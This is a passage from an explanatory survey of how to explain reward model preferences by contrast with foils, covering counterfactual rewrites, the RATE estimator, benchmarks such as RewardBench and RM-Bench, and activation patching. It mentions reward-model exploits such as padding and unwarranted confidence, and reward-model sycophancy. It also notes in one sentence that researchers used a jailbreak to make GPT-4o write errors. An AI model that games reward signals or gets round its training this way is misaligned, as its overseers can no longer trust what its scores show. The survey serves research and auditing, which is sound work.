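The researchers trained RewardExplainer in two stages. It first learned to imitate mechanisms that GPT-4o had written for 4,825 pairs of responses. It then proposed several mechanisms for each of 4,000 pairs, which the researchers tested by rewriting the responses. A language model first checked that the behavior was clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the lower-scoring one. Like Lipton's Difference Condition, this check excludes anything the two responses share. Another model then added the behavior to the lower-scoring response, which should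 raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score.

If both scores moved as expected, the mechanism became a positive example for the second stage of training; otherwise it became a negative example. In that stage, the researchers trained the explainer with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to write the positive examples and less likely to write the negative ones.

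In this test, any change in the expected direction counts as a success, even if the preference doesn't flip. In one example, a user asked how many legs a MacBook has, and one response scored 3.61 and the other −3.13. All three of RewardExplainer's mechanisms passed in both directions, but even the most effective addition raised the lower-scoring response only to 2.61. By Jiang and colleagues' definition, all six rewrites would be semifactuals.

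"Explaining Reward Model Judgments as Contrastive Questions" evaluates RewardExplainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. The table shows how often adding the behavior, removing it, and both together changed the scores as expected. The RewardExplainer figures are for its smallest version, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Source of the explanation | FsfairX: add / remove / both | Skywork: add / remove / both | RM-Mistral: add / remove / both |
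|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 27% / 28% / 21% | 30% / 28% / 23% | 25% / 26% / 19% |
| GPT-4o | 46% / 44% / 36% | 50% / 44% / 35% | 49% / 47% / 38% |
| RewardExplainer, first stage only | 45% / 42% / 32% | 40% / 35% / 27% | 49% / 47% / 38% |
| RewardExplainer, fully trained | 65% / 59% / 48% | 59% / 52% / 41% | 56% / 53% / 43% |

After the first stage, RewardExplainer was no better than GPT-4o, so its advantage came from the reward model's feedback. Its advantage over the attributes is less informative, because GPT-4o had to choose three of them in advance, whereas Jiang and colleagues' method tries all 15 and reports what happened. The low scores show that attribute names make poor guesses, but they don't show that the original method gives wrong answers.

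The success rates may also depend heavily on the initial check. If rewrites changed scores at random, both rewrites would fail about a quarter of the time. For the attributes, both failed about 65% of the time on FsfairX, possibly because many attributes didn't distinguish the two responses and so counted as failures in both directions. The fully trained RewardExplainer failed in both directions about 25% of the time.

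The researchers had two language models grade rewrites of 50 pairs on how well they changed only the intended behavior. The average grades were above 9 out of 10, but one published example looks doubtful. The prompt is a question about why cattle can fly, and the proposed mechanism is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was muddled and at one point suggested that cattle have wings. Its rewrite added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But this change made the answer clearer and more accurate as well as more direct. The rewrite of the higher-scoring response is a cleaner test of directness because it mostly moved the denial to the end, and it lowered the score by only 1.31.

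Other examples are more convincing. In one, the task is to solve $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, and the correct answer is $v = -1$. Both responses were wrong, but the one that showed its steps and answered 24 scored 2.4 points higher than the one that only stated 4. Removing the steps lowered its score by 3.6 points, so the reward model then preferred the other response. The original preference therefore depended on the steps, even though they led to a wrong answer.

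He and colleagues later used mechanisms of this kind to correct reward models. In cases where a reward model disagreed with human annotators, they found behaviors such as padding, polished wording and unwarranted confidence. They added these behaviors to rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better response. Accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2% to 77.8% for FsfairX, from 70.2% to 78.7% for RM-Mistral and from 76.9% to 78.0% for Skywork. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, 76.2% and 77.6% respectively, so the targeted examples account for only part of the improvement.

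### Many edits for one judgment

Several edits can flip the same preference, and it is often unclear which one to report. *Why Here and Not There?* (2022) calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

In the toy model, A loses to B4 if we remove A's source or make A wrong. Neither edit changes length, which is where the two responses differ. As with B2, removing A's advantage produces only a tie. To flip the judgment, we have to make A worse than the foil in some respect, and there may be many ways to do that.

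*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) shows that some of this ambiguity is unavoidable. The paper distinguishes explanations that identify the part of the input a decision depended on from explanations that give new values that would change the decision. An ideal explanation of the first type would name a part of the input where any change, with everything else held fixed, changes the decision. The paper proves that no method can always find such an explanation.

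In their example, a program suggests an outing based on the weather and a friend's favorite activity. For a freezing day and a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. It would suggest the beach on a hot day but still the cinema on a mild one, so "because it was freezing" doesn't establish what it would suggest at other temperatures. Changing the activity, or both features, also changes the suggestion for some values but not others.

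A response can become less clear in many ways, and only some of them may flip a preference. Jiang and colleagues made one rewrite per attribute for each response. If the preference flipped, at least one way of changing the attribute could flip it, but if it didn't, a different rewrite still might have flipped it.

Amgoud and Cooper also find that nearly all existing methods guarantee only that the new values change the decision for this particular input. Adding a source to B2 lets it beat a version of A without one, but adding one to B3 has no effect. The explanation "It would have won with a source" is therefore true of B2 but a poor guide to improving responses in general.

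A common reply is to report several edits. Wachter and colleagues recommended this because the smallest change isn't always the most useful one, for example if the applicant can't make it. The edits don't contradict each other, since A would have lost to B4 in either case. This reply works for Jiang and colleagues' method if readers see all the rewrites, including the failed ones, but less well if they see only one or two, because whoever selects those can choose flattering ones. Readers may also assume that an attribute missing from the list didn't matter. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference in the case of race. A counterfactual that changes an applicant's race shows that the decision depended on it, but the decision may still have depended on race if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

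### Adversarial edits

A small edit may also flip a preference for a reason that has little to do with quality. Researchers who study the security of image classifiers deliberately search for such edits, called adversarial examples. These are tiny changes to a picture, often barely visible, that make the classifier give the wrong label. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that this is essentially the same search as theirs and called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

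Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, say that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and argue that they differ in whether the changed features mean anything to people. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for producing them are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart the methods' results can be.

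Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that a model must misclassify an adversarial example but need not misclassify a counterfactual. A classifier that labels every picture correctly would have no adversarial examples, yet we could still ask what would turn a 3 into a 9 and get a sensible answer. In a loan example, a higher salary is an ordinary counterfactual. If claiming to own two more pets also gets the loan approved, that claim is an adversarial example, because the applicant can use it to trick the bank.

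Freiesleben also explains why searches for the nearest change so often find changes that merely trick the model. There are far more possible images than realistic ones, and the training images of different classes are far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike anything in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such inputs. The same is probably true of text, since most strings of words aren't plausible answers to any question.

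A reward model's judgment is correct when it matches people's preferences. If we edit A to make it wrong and it then loses to B2, most people would agree with the new ranking, but most would not agree if adding an insult made a response win. An auditor can learn something true about the reward model from both edits, and the second may be more useful because it reveals a fault. But a user who wants to know what was good about the winning response would learn nothing from the insult. Someone has to judge the rewritten pair to tell the two kinds of edit apart, and Jiang and colleagues leave collecting these labels to future work.

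Using a language model to write fluent, attribute-based edits avoids the nonsense strings that an unrestricted search would find. But the rewording, rather than the attribute, might still have caused the flip. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on RewardBench examples altered in ways that should preserve the meaning or the ranking. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes reWordBench's 28 types of change, which include paraphrasing, translating a text into another language and back, and converting it to speech and back. The top reward models on RewardBench were all brittle under such changes.

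If the preference flips after GPT-4o makes a response "less clear", the flip is therefore hard to interpret without a control. An auditor could have the same model paraphrase each response without changing any attribute, then compare how often this flips the preference with how often changing each attribute does. The same control would help with RewardExplainer's test, which would count a paraphrase as a success if it happened to change the score slightly in the right direction. Researchers can also rewrite each response twice, so that both versions show the effects of rewriting.

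## Averaging over many foils: attribute effects and test sets

If removing the source from a response reverses the reward model's preference between two responses, that preference depended on the source. An auditor usually wants to know something more general, such as how much citing a source affects the reward model's scores across thousands of responses. The obvious method is to subtract the average score of responses that don't cite a source from the average score of those that do.

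In the toy model, A, B1 and B4 cite a source and score 5, 1 and 4, an average of 3.33. B2 and B3 don't cite one and average 1. The difference is 2.33 points, although a source never adds more than 2 points to any response. The sourced group has a larger share of correct answers (two in three, against one in two) and of long ones (two in three, against none), so part of the difference comes from correctness and length rather than the source.

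In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) call this the naive method and warn that it can find a large effect for an attribute that doesn't affect the reward. If the negative reviews in a dataset contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes only typos will seem to penalize negative reviews. Such overlaps are common. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses counts of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as signs of four separate biases, but longer answers tend to have more of all four.

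Prompt offsets can also bias the naive estimate. If the sourced responses mostly answer medical questions and the reward model scores everything on those prompts 3 points higher, sources will seem to be worth up to 3 extra points. Two reward models with identical margins could therefore give naive estimates of opposite sign.

### Adding an attribute and removing it

An attribute effect avoids both problems because it compares each response with a version of itself. Let $W$ be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be versions of the response with and without it that are otherwise identical. The average effect, which statisticians call the average treatment effect, is

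$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $X$ is the prompt. Both versions answer the same prompt, so the offset cancels. The dataset contains only one version of each response, and somebody has to write the other.

We can also average over only the responses that have the attribute, or only those that lack it. The foil is the same response with the attribute removed in the first case and added in the second.

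| Response | Score with a source | Score without | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (has a source) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B1 (has a source) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B4 (has a source) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B2 (has none) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B3 (has none) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing sources from the three responses that have them costs 1.33 points on average. Adding sources to the two that lack them gains 1 point on average. Over all five responses, the average effect is 1.2, about half the naive figure. The naive figure is the removal effect plus whatever lead the first group would have had anyway:

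$$\underbrace{2.33}_{\text{naive}} = \underbrace{1.33}_{\text{effect of removal}} + \underbrace{(2 - 1)}_{\text{lead without sources}}.$$

A developer who wants to know what a chatbot would gain by adding sources to its answers needs to estimate the effect of adding them, and one who plans to strip sources out needs to estimate the effect of removing them. Reber and colleagues see no reason to expect these effects to match, and their estimates of the two sometimes differed substantially for real reward models. In tests by He and colleagues, adding a behavior also had a different success rate from removing it.

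### Rewriting twice

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrites each response to reverse the attribute, with instructions to change nothing else. It often changes other things anyway, such as fixing typos. GPT-4o therefore rewrites its own rewrite to restore the attribute, and the method compares the two rewrites with each other. The original's score plays no part. For a response $y$ that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

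$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 0)\big),$$

where $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ with the attribute set to $w$. For a response that lacks the attribute, GPT-4o adds it first and then removes it. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews in this way cost about $60.

In one example, the attribute is whether a review starts with a vowel. A review beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see some of my favorite stars", also fixing the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When it put "It was" back, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, whereas comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

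Reber and colleagues prove that the method is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. The second is that the score is a sum of two parts,

$$R = R_{W,Z}(x, w, z) + R_\xi(x, \xi),$$

where $z$ stands for everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for everything it might disturb, such as spelling. If $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the disturbed features after the first and second rewrites, the expected difference between the rewrites is

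$$R_{W,Z}(x, 1, z) - R_{W,Z}(x, 0, z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(x, \xi_2)] - \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(x, \xi_1)].$$

By the first assumption, $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ come from the same distribution, so the last two terms cancel and leave the effect of the attribute. Individual pairs can still be wrong, because only the averages have to match.

The second assumption fails in the toy model if GPT-4o corrects factual errors. Suppose it corrects every wrong answer, whether it is adding or removing a source. Both rewrites of B3 would then be correct, and a source would seem to add 2 points to B3 instead of 0. The estimated effect would be 2 for all five responses, giving an average of 2 instead of the true 1.2. The correction is the same in both directions, but it still distorts the estimate because the effect of a source depends on whether the answer is correct.

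The first assumption is doubtful for length. Shortening an answer can delete details that GPT-4o cannot recover when it lengthens the answer again. One long answer about fielding in baseball and cricket scored 0.140 originally, 0.133 after shortening and 0.125 after lengthening. Reber and colleagues say that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that the theorem only shows that the method can work.

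Some attributes also make no sense for some responses. When GPT-4o was asked to rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes to be negative, it produced the phrases "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square".

### Testing the method

Reber and colleagues checked the estimates on cases where they knew the answer. In the typo experiment, they scrambled words only in the reviews that started with a vowel and scored the reviews with FsfairX. A review's first letter should hardly affect its score, so the estimated effect should be near zero. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

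For a second test, they used a classifier that judges whether a review is positive and treated its output as a reward. Length should have little effect on this output. They sampled reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose in steps from 50% to 100%, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell to zero. The naive estimate of length's effect grew as length and positivity became more correlated. The single-rewrite estimate stayed small but drifted downward, and RATE's estimate hardly moved.

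A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores while making helpful responses increasingly complex. The true effect was unknown, so the test checked whether the estimate stayed constant, and RATE's nearly did. But an accurate estimate would stay constant only if the effect of helpfulness doesn't depend on complexity. In the toy model, the average effect of a source is 2 if every answer is correct and 0 if every answer is wrong, so an accurate estimate would change with the mix of correct and wrong answers.

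When Reber and colleagues applied both methods to leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that much of what researchers call length bias may come from naive comparisons. NCSOFT built one of the tested models to try to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. With RATE, Reber and colleagues found less improvement on length than with the naive method, and evidence that the new model may penalize complexity.

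Eight randomly chosen answers from the paper's appendix illustrate the difference, although eight are too few to measure an effect. Between the original and its first rewrite, ArmoRM scored the longer text higher in all eight, by an average of 0.019. Between the two rewrites, the longer text led in only five of the eight, by an average of 0.002. One short original scored 0.117. Its longer rewrite scored 0.155, and the score fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than length, perhaps the cleaner prose.

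### When an effect is a fault

Even an accurate attribute effect doesn't show whether the reward model is wrong, because people may like the attribute too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewrites to test five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. They made 100 pairs of rewrites for each attribute and also had three people choose between the two versions in each pair.

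The reward models tested preferred the list-formatted version in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. People liked lists too, so the models disagreed with most people in only about 15% of the list pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the disagreement rate was over 50%. An auditor who ranked attributes by effect alone would have identified lists as the worst fault.

All four reward models in the study learned from the same preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 of its pairs, annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response had one, and the response with more jargon 54.4% of the time. The reward models may have learned much stronger preferences from these modest ones. On average across the five attributes, having more of an attribute correlated at 0.36 with a reward model's choices in the rewritten pairs, and at −0.12 with people's choices.

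### Is an attribute effect a contrastive explanation?

Reber and colleagues say their question "fundamentally differs" from the one behind counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to one input that alters the model's output, while RATE measures the average change in score over many pairs.

The two can give different results, since length in the toy model has an attribute effect of 1 but a flip rate of 0. But "fundamentally" is too strong, because every term in RATE's average compares a response with a foil that differs in one attribute. Jiang and colleagues used very similar rewritten text, but counted reversals instead of measuring how far the score moved.

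The greater difference is between explaining one judgment and describing a population. In the toy model, the average effect of a source is 1.2 points, but the effect on any single response is either 0 or 2. If extra length raised the scores of short answers and lowered those of long ones, the average effect could be zero even for a reward model that is very sensitive to length. Averages of Shapley values can hide effects in the same way. Someone asking why A beat B2 therefore needs the effect on A, and an auditor who reports an average should also report how much the individual effects vary and which responses were averaged.

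### Where benchmarks get their rejected responses

A benchmark score is also an average over foils. It is the share of test items on which the reward model scores the better response highest. Its meaning depends on where the worse responses came from.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) takes many of its rejected responses from weaker language models. One set of chat prompts pairs responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. The two responses probably differ in accuracy, fluency, detail and formatting at once, so a reward model could succeed by favoring any of these. The reward model FsfairX got 99.4% of the chat items right, but only 65.1% of the harder chat items, where many of the rejected responses answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

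The coding items isolate correctness better than the math items, because they pair working code with a buggy version. The math items pair human-written reference solutions with wrong solutions by a language model, so a reward model could do well on them by preferring human writing.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared one good response with three bad ones on most of their 1,865 prompts. For factual questions, they told language models to make subtle errors or collected natural ones, and kept only responses whose accuracy two other models agreed on. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", a program checked which responses complied. To get off-topic responses, they altered the prompt slightly before a language model answered it.

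Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. Some of that drop comes from having more foils. If a reward model scores the good response above each foil 90% of the time, independently, that response will outscore all three only 73% of the time. In practice the results are not independent, since all three comparisons use the same good response, so the effect is probably smaller.

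The benchmark also has 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if every correct answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. A single foil per question would not show whether a reward model strongly prefers "red" to "green".

Malik and colleagues then tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in practice. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses, and the scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the choices. For PPO training, the scores were useful for ruling out poor reward models but did little to separate decent ones from good ones. Training also went much worse when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, even when the reward model scored high.

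### Crossing correctness with style

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to make the two responses differ only in correctness. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, both good and bad. For chat, the researchers made GPT-4o insert factual errors by using a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training. For math and code, they sampled repeatedly until they had both a right and a wrong answer.

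In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct response that described Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the response wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same error scored 4.66.

GPT-4o also wrote each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Each prompt therefore has nine pairings of a correct and a wrong response. Liu and colleagues call a pairing easy if the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong response is more elaborate. Two models with nearly the same overall accuracy had very different results across these three categories.

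| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The first favors elaborate answers and the second favors plain ones. This preference appears only when the foil's style changes, so neither the average nor the matched pairs would have revealed it. Most of the leading models in 2024 resembled the first. The top-ranked one, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy pairings and 46.6% on hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

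The responses aren't perfectly matched. In the chat items, the detailed wrong answers averaged 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a preference for length lowers accuracy even on the "normal" pairings. For harmful requests, a different language model wrote the bad responses.

### Every one-token response

Benchmark designers have to choose their foils, but when responses are very short, researchers can try them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Because all the tokens answer the same prompt, any token can serve as the foil for any other.

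Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma 2 put "love" and "wonder" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one built on Llama 3.2 put "freedom" first, and most of its lowest-ranked items were fragments of computer code. Across all ten models, similarity in RewardBench rank and a shared base model together accounted for 80% of the variation in how closely two rankings agreed.

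Most of these comparisons are of little interest because they involve tokens, such as ".assertFalse", that make no sense as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. But these tokens can be useful reference points. The Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" below nearly every code fragment in its vocabulary, so the word did not score low just because it is an odd answer. Christian and colleagues suspect that terms for minority groups appear too often in the unsafe responses that annotators reject. A benchmark would have revealed the low score only if someone had thought to include the word.

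The researchers also tried a prompt asking for the worst thing ever. This did not simply reverse the earlier ranking, since many tokens scored badly on both prompts and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was. Like all naive comparisons, this one is weak because common words may differ from rare ones in other ways. It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to full-length responses.

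### Five reward models, several kinds of foil

The five-model study by Fein and colleagues, which found that several newer reward models penalize padding, also tested for overconfidence by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer. All five models scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer with the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. This is good evidence about the hedge itself because the hedged and plain answers are otherwise nearly identical.

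To test sycophancy, they changed the prompt instead of the response. They took questions for which a reward model had scored the correct option highest and added a suggestion from the user. The table shows how often the model then favored the user's suggestion.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
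| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. AllenAI-Llama-8B looks clearly deferential. DeBERTa's case is less clear because it abandoned a correct answer 40% of the time even when the user agreed with that answer. Any change to the prompt may disrupt its judgment. Without the second column as a control, DeBERTa would have looked like the most sycophantic of the five models.

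The evidence on writing style is weaker. Fein and colleagues conclude that reward models favor or penalize the styles of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlations were only about 0.1 in size, though some individual ones reached 0.2 to 0.4. The responses also answer different prompts and differ in quality, so a language model that writes better answers would produce a similar correlation.

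### Do the studies of length conflict?

Findings about length seem inconsistent. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that ordinary reward models strongly prefer shorter answers in math, while on RM-Bench most reward models favor longer ones. Fein and colleagues found both patterns in Skywork-Llama-8B. It penalized padded answers to math questions, but its scores on RewardBench 2 correlated with length at 0.27.

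| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | Longer and shorter rewrites of one answer | Length matters much less than naive comparisons suggest |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Wordier and plainer rewrites of one answer | Wordier version preferred in 60.1% of pairs |
| Liu and colleagues | Plainer correct answer against more elaborate wrong one | Top-ranked model right 46.6% of the time |
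| Fein and colleagues | Correct answer, padded or not, against a wrong one | Several newer models less accurate when the correct answer is padded |
| Fein and colleagues | Responses to many prompts, pooled | Longer responses score higher |
| *Factored Causal Representation Learning* | Preferred answers to many math problems, pooled | Longer answers score lower |

The two pooled results are weak evidence about the effect of length itself. Hard math problems tend to need longer solutions, and a reward model may score all responses to them lower, either because of the prompt offset or because the solutions are worse. On RewardBench 2, the prompts that call for long answers may have higher offsets. Fein and colleagues also had reward models score 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts, and calculated the correlation with length separately for each prompt. Its average size over the five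 models was 0.10 for general instructions and 0.08 for math. Length is therefore much less correlated with the scores when the foils answer the same prompt.

FsfairX appears in both *RATE* and *RM-Bench*, so it is a good test of whether the remaining results conflict. On RM-Bench, its accuracy fell from 86.5% when the correct answer was more elaborate to 43.3% when the wrong answer was, yet RATE found that length had only a modest effect on its scores. The two studies changed different things. For RM-Bench, GPT-4o made concise answers by summarizing detailed ones, which removes information, and some of the longer answers also had Markdown formatting. For RATE, GPT-4o was instructed to change only the length. Both results make sense if FsfairX rewards detail and formatting more than length.

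The same distinction may explain the results on math. The older Skywork model got only 28.4% of RM-Bench's hard math pairings right, whereas the newer ones in the five-model study penalized wordy solutions. A summary of a solution can leave out steps that a reward model values, while padding adds words without adding steps. The newer models' curated training data may also have contributed. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test one reward model on both kinds of foil for the same problems.

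The 60.1% figure is also compatible with RATE's small effects, because it measures how often the wordier version won, not by how much. The rewriting also added some content. For example, one plain sentence about the benefits of exercise became a long one that mentioned jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day.

Some reward models reward padding. DeBERTa did no better than chance on math answers until the correct answer was padded. The foil was the same wrong answer in both cases, so confounding in the dataset can't explain the change. This result still conflicts with Reber and colleagues' suggestion that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation, though their explanation is more plausible for the newer models they tested.

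The choice of comparison affects whether an attempt to remove length bias looks successful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two remedies: balancing the lengths of responses in the training data and separating length from the rest of the reward. Both weakened the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. A developer who measures bias by that correlation would count both remedies as successes.

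## Foils in the analysis of a reward model's internals

An auditor can rewrite responses to find out that a reward model favors detail rather than length, but this doesn't show how the network computes that preference. Researchers who study a network's internals record the numbers it computes between input and output and try to identify the parts responsible for a result. An engineer can trace a single score this way, so an explanation without a foil looks most promising in this kind of analysis.

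### The margin as a difference between two states

The last layer of a scalar reward model multiplies each number in the internal state by a weight and adds up the results. Write $h_A$ for the state at the last token of response A, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant. Then

$$r(x, A) = w^\top h_A + b.$$

The list of weights $w$ is as long as the state, so we can picture it as a direction in the space of possible states, called the reward direction. Moving the state along this direction raises the score, and moving it at right angles leaves the score unchanged. For A and a foil B,

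$$r(x, A) - r(x, B) = w^\top (h_A - h_B).$$

Subtracting the two rewards cancels the constant and any part of the state that is the same for both responses, such as information about the prompt alone. Changing the foil changes $h_A - h_B$ but not the reward direction.

In ordinary language models, by contrast, the foil changes the direction and leaves the state $h$ the same. These models have a separate list of weights $u$ for every word they might produce, so the scores of a predicted word $t$ and an alternative $f$ differ by $(u_t - u_f)^\top h$, apart from any constants.

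*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) used such differences to explain word predictions. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 predicted "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but little else. In the contrastive explanations, "dog" favored "barking" over the foil "crying", and "stop" favored it over the foil "walking". One of the paper's methods calculates the gradient of the difference between the predicted word's score and the foil's, $q(t \mid x) - q(f \mid x)$, with respect to each input word. The foil affects this gradient because both scores depend on the same input. A second response's reward doesn't depend on the words in response A, so subtracting it from A's reward leaves the gradient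 with respect to those words unchanged.

In tests on 12 kinds of grammatical contrast, contrastive explanations were generally better than non-contrastive ones at picking out the word that determines the grammar. For example, "teenagers" is the word that calls for "themselves" rather than "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping". Ten graduate students in machine learning also guessed which of two words GPT-2 had favored. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Adding the foil to the explanation raised their accuracy from 64.0% to 65.6% with a gradient method and from 63.1% to 64.6% with a method that erases words. These gains are small, especially since choosing between two words is a task that suits contrastive explanations.

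Yin and Neubig also grouped foils by the evidence needed to rule them out, and grammatically similar foils tended to end up in the same group. When the predicted word was "he", for example, one group consisted of female pronouns.

### Dividing the margin among layers

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, builds its final state by addition. It starts with a representation $e$ of the token, and each layer adds the output of two sublayers: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Call their outputs in layer $\ell$ $a^{(\ell)}$ and $m^{(\ell)}$. Then

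$$h = e + \sum_{\ell} \big(a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}\big),$$

and the margin divides in the same way:

$$w^\top(h_A - h_B) = w^\top(e_A - e_B) + \sum_{\ell} \Big[ w^\top\big(a^{(\ell)}_A - a^{(\ell)}_B\big) + w^\top\big(m^{(\ell)}_A - m^{(\ell)}_B\big) \Big].$$

Each term is the number of points that one sublayer adds to the margin.

Suppose the toy reward model is a network with three layers. Layer 1 adds 1 point if the response is long. Layer 2 adds 2 points if it is correct. Layer 3 adds 2 points if the response cites a source and layer 2 has marked it as correct. The layers contribute 1, 2 and 2 points to A's score of 5, but their contributions to A's margin differ for each foil.

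| Foil | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | A's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (wrong, sourced, long) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B2 (correct, unsourced, short) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| B3 (wrong, unsourced, short) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| B4 (correct, sourced, short) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Most real networks rescale the final state before the last layer, dividing it by a number that depends on the state's overall size. Suppose a sublayer's output is worth 10 points before rescaling in both responses, and the network divides A's state by 1 and the foil's by 1.25. The sublayer then contributes 10 points to A and 8 to the foil, so it adds 2 points to the margin even though its output was identical. Shared activity therefore cancels exactly only if the two states have the same size. Nadaf, whose reward-lens software performs this kind of division, leaves out the rescaling when projecting the states of earlier layers,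 and reports that this makes little difference to where in the network a preference appears.

The division shows where points enter the final state, but not what caused them. For example, when A is compared with B1, the division assigns 2 points to layer 3 because A is correct and B1 is wrong, but layer 2 detected that difference.

### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find causes. They run the network on one input and save its activity, then run it on a second input while overwriting one component's activity with the saved copy. If the output changes, the difference in that component's activity between the two inputs affects the output.

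*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates how the choice of inputs determines what a patching experiment can find. A language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the network that process the landmark. Copying them from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that respond to the language. Neither test detects a component that responds the same way to the two inputs being compared, however important it is. This is close to Lipton's Difference Condition, which excludes causes that the fact and the foil share.

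With a reward model, the two inputs can be the two responses in a preference pair, so the experimenter chooses the foil by choosing the second response. Copying activity from the foil's run into A's run tests whether A's original activity was necessary for its score. Copying activity from A's run into the foil's run tests whether A's activity is sufficient to raise the foil's score. The table shows both tests on the toy network.

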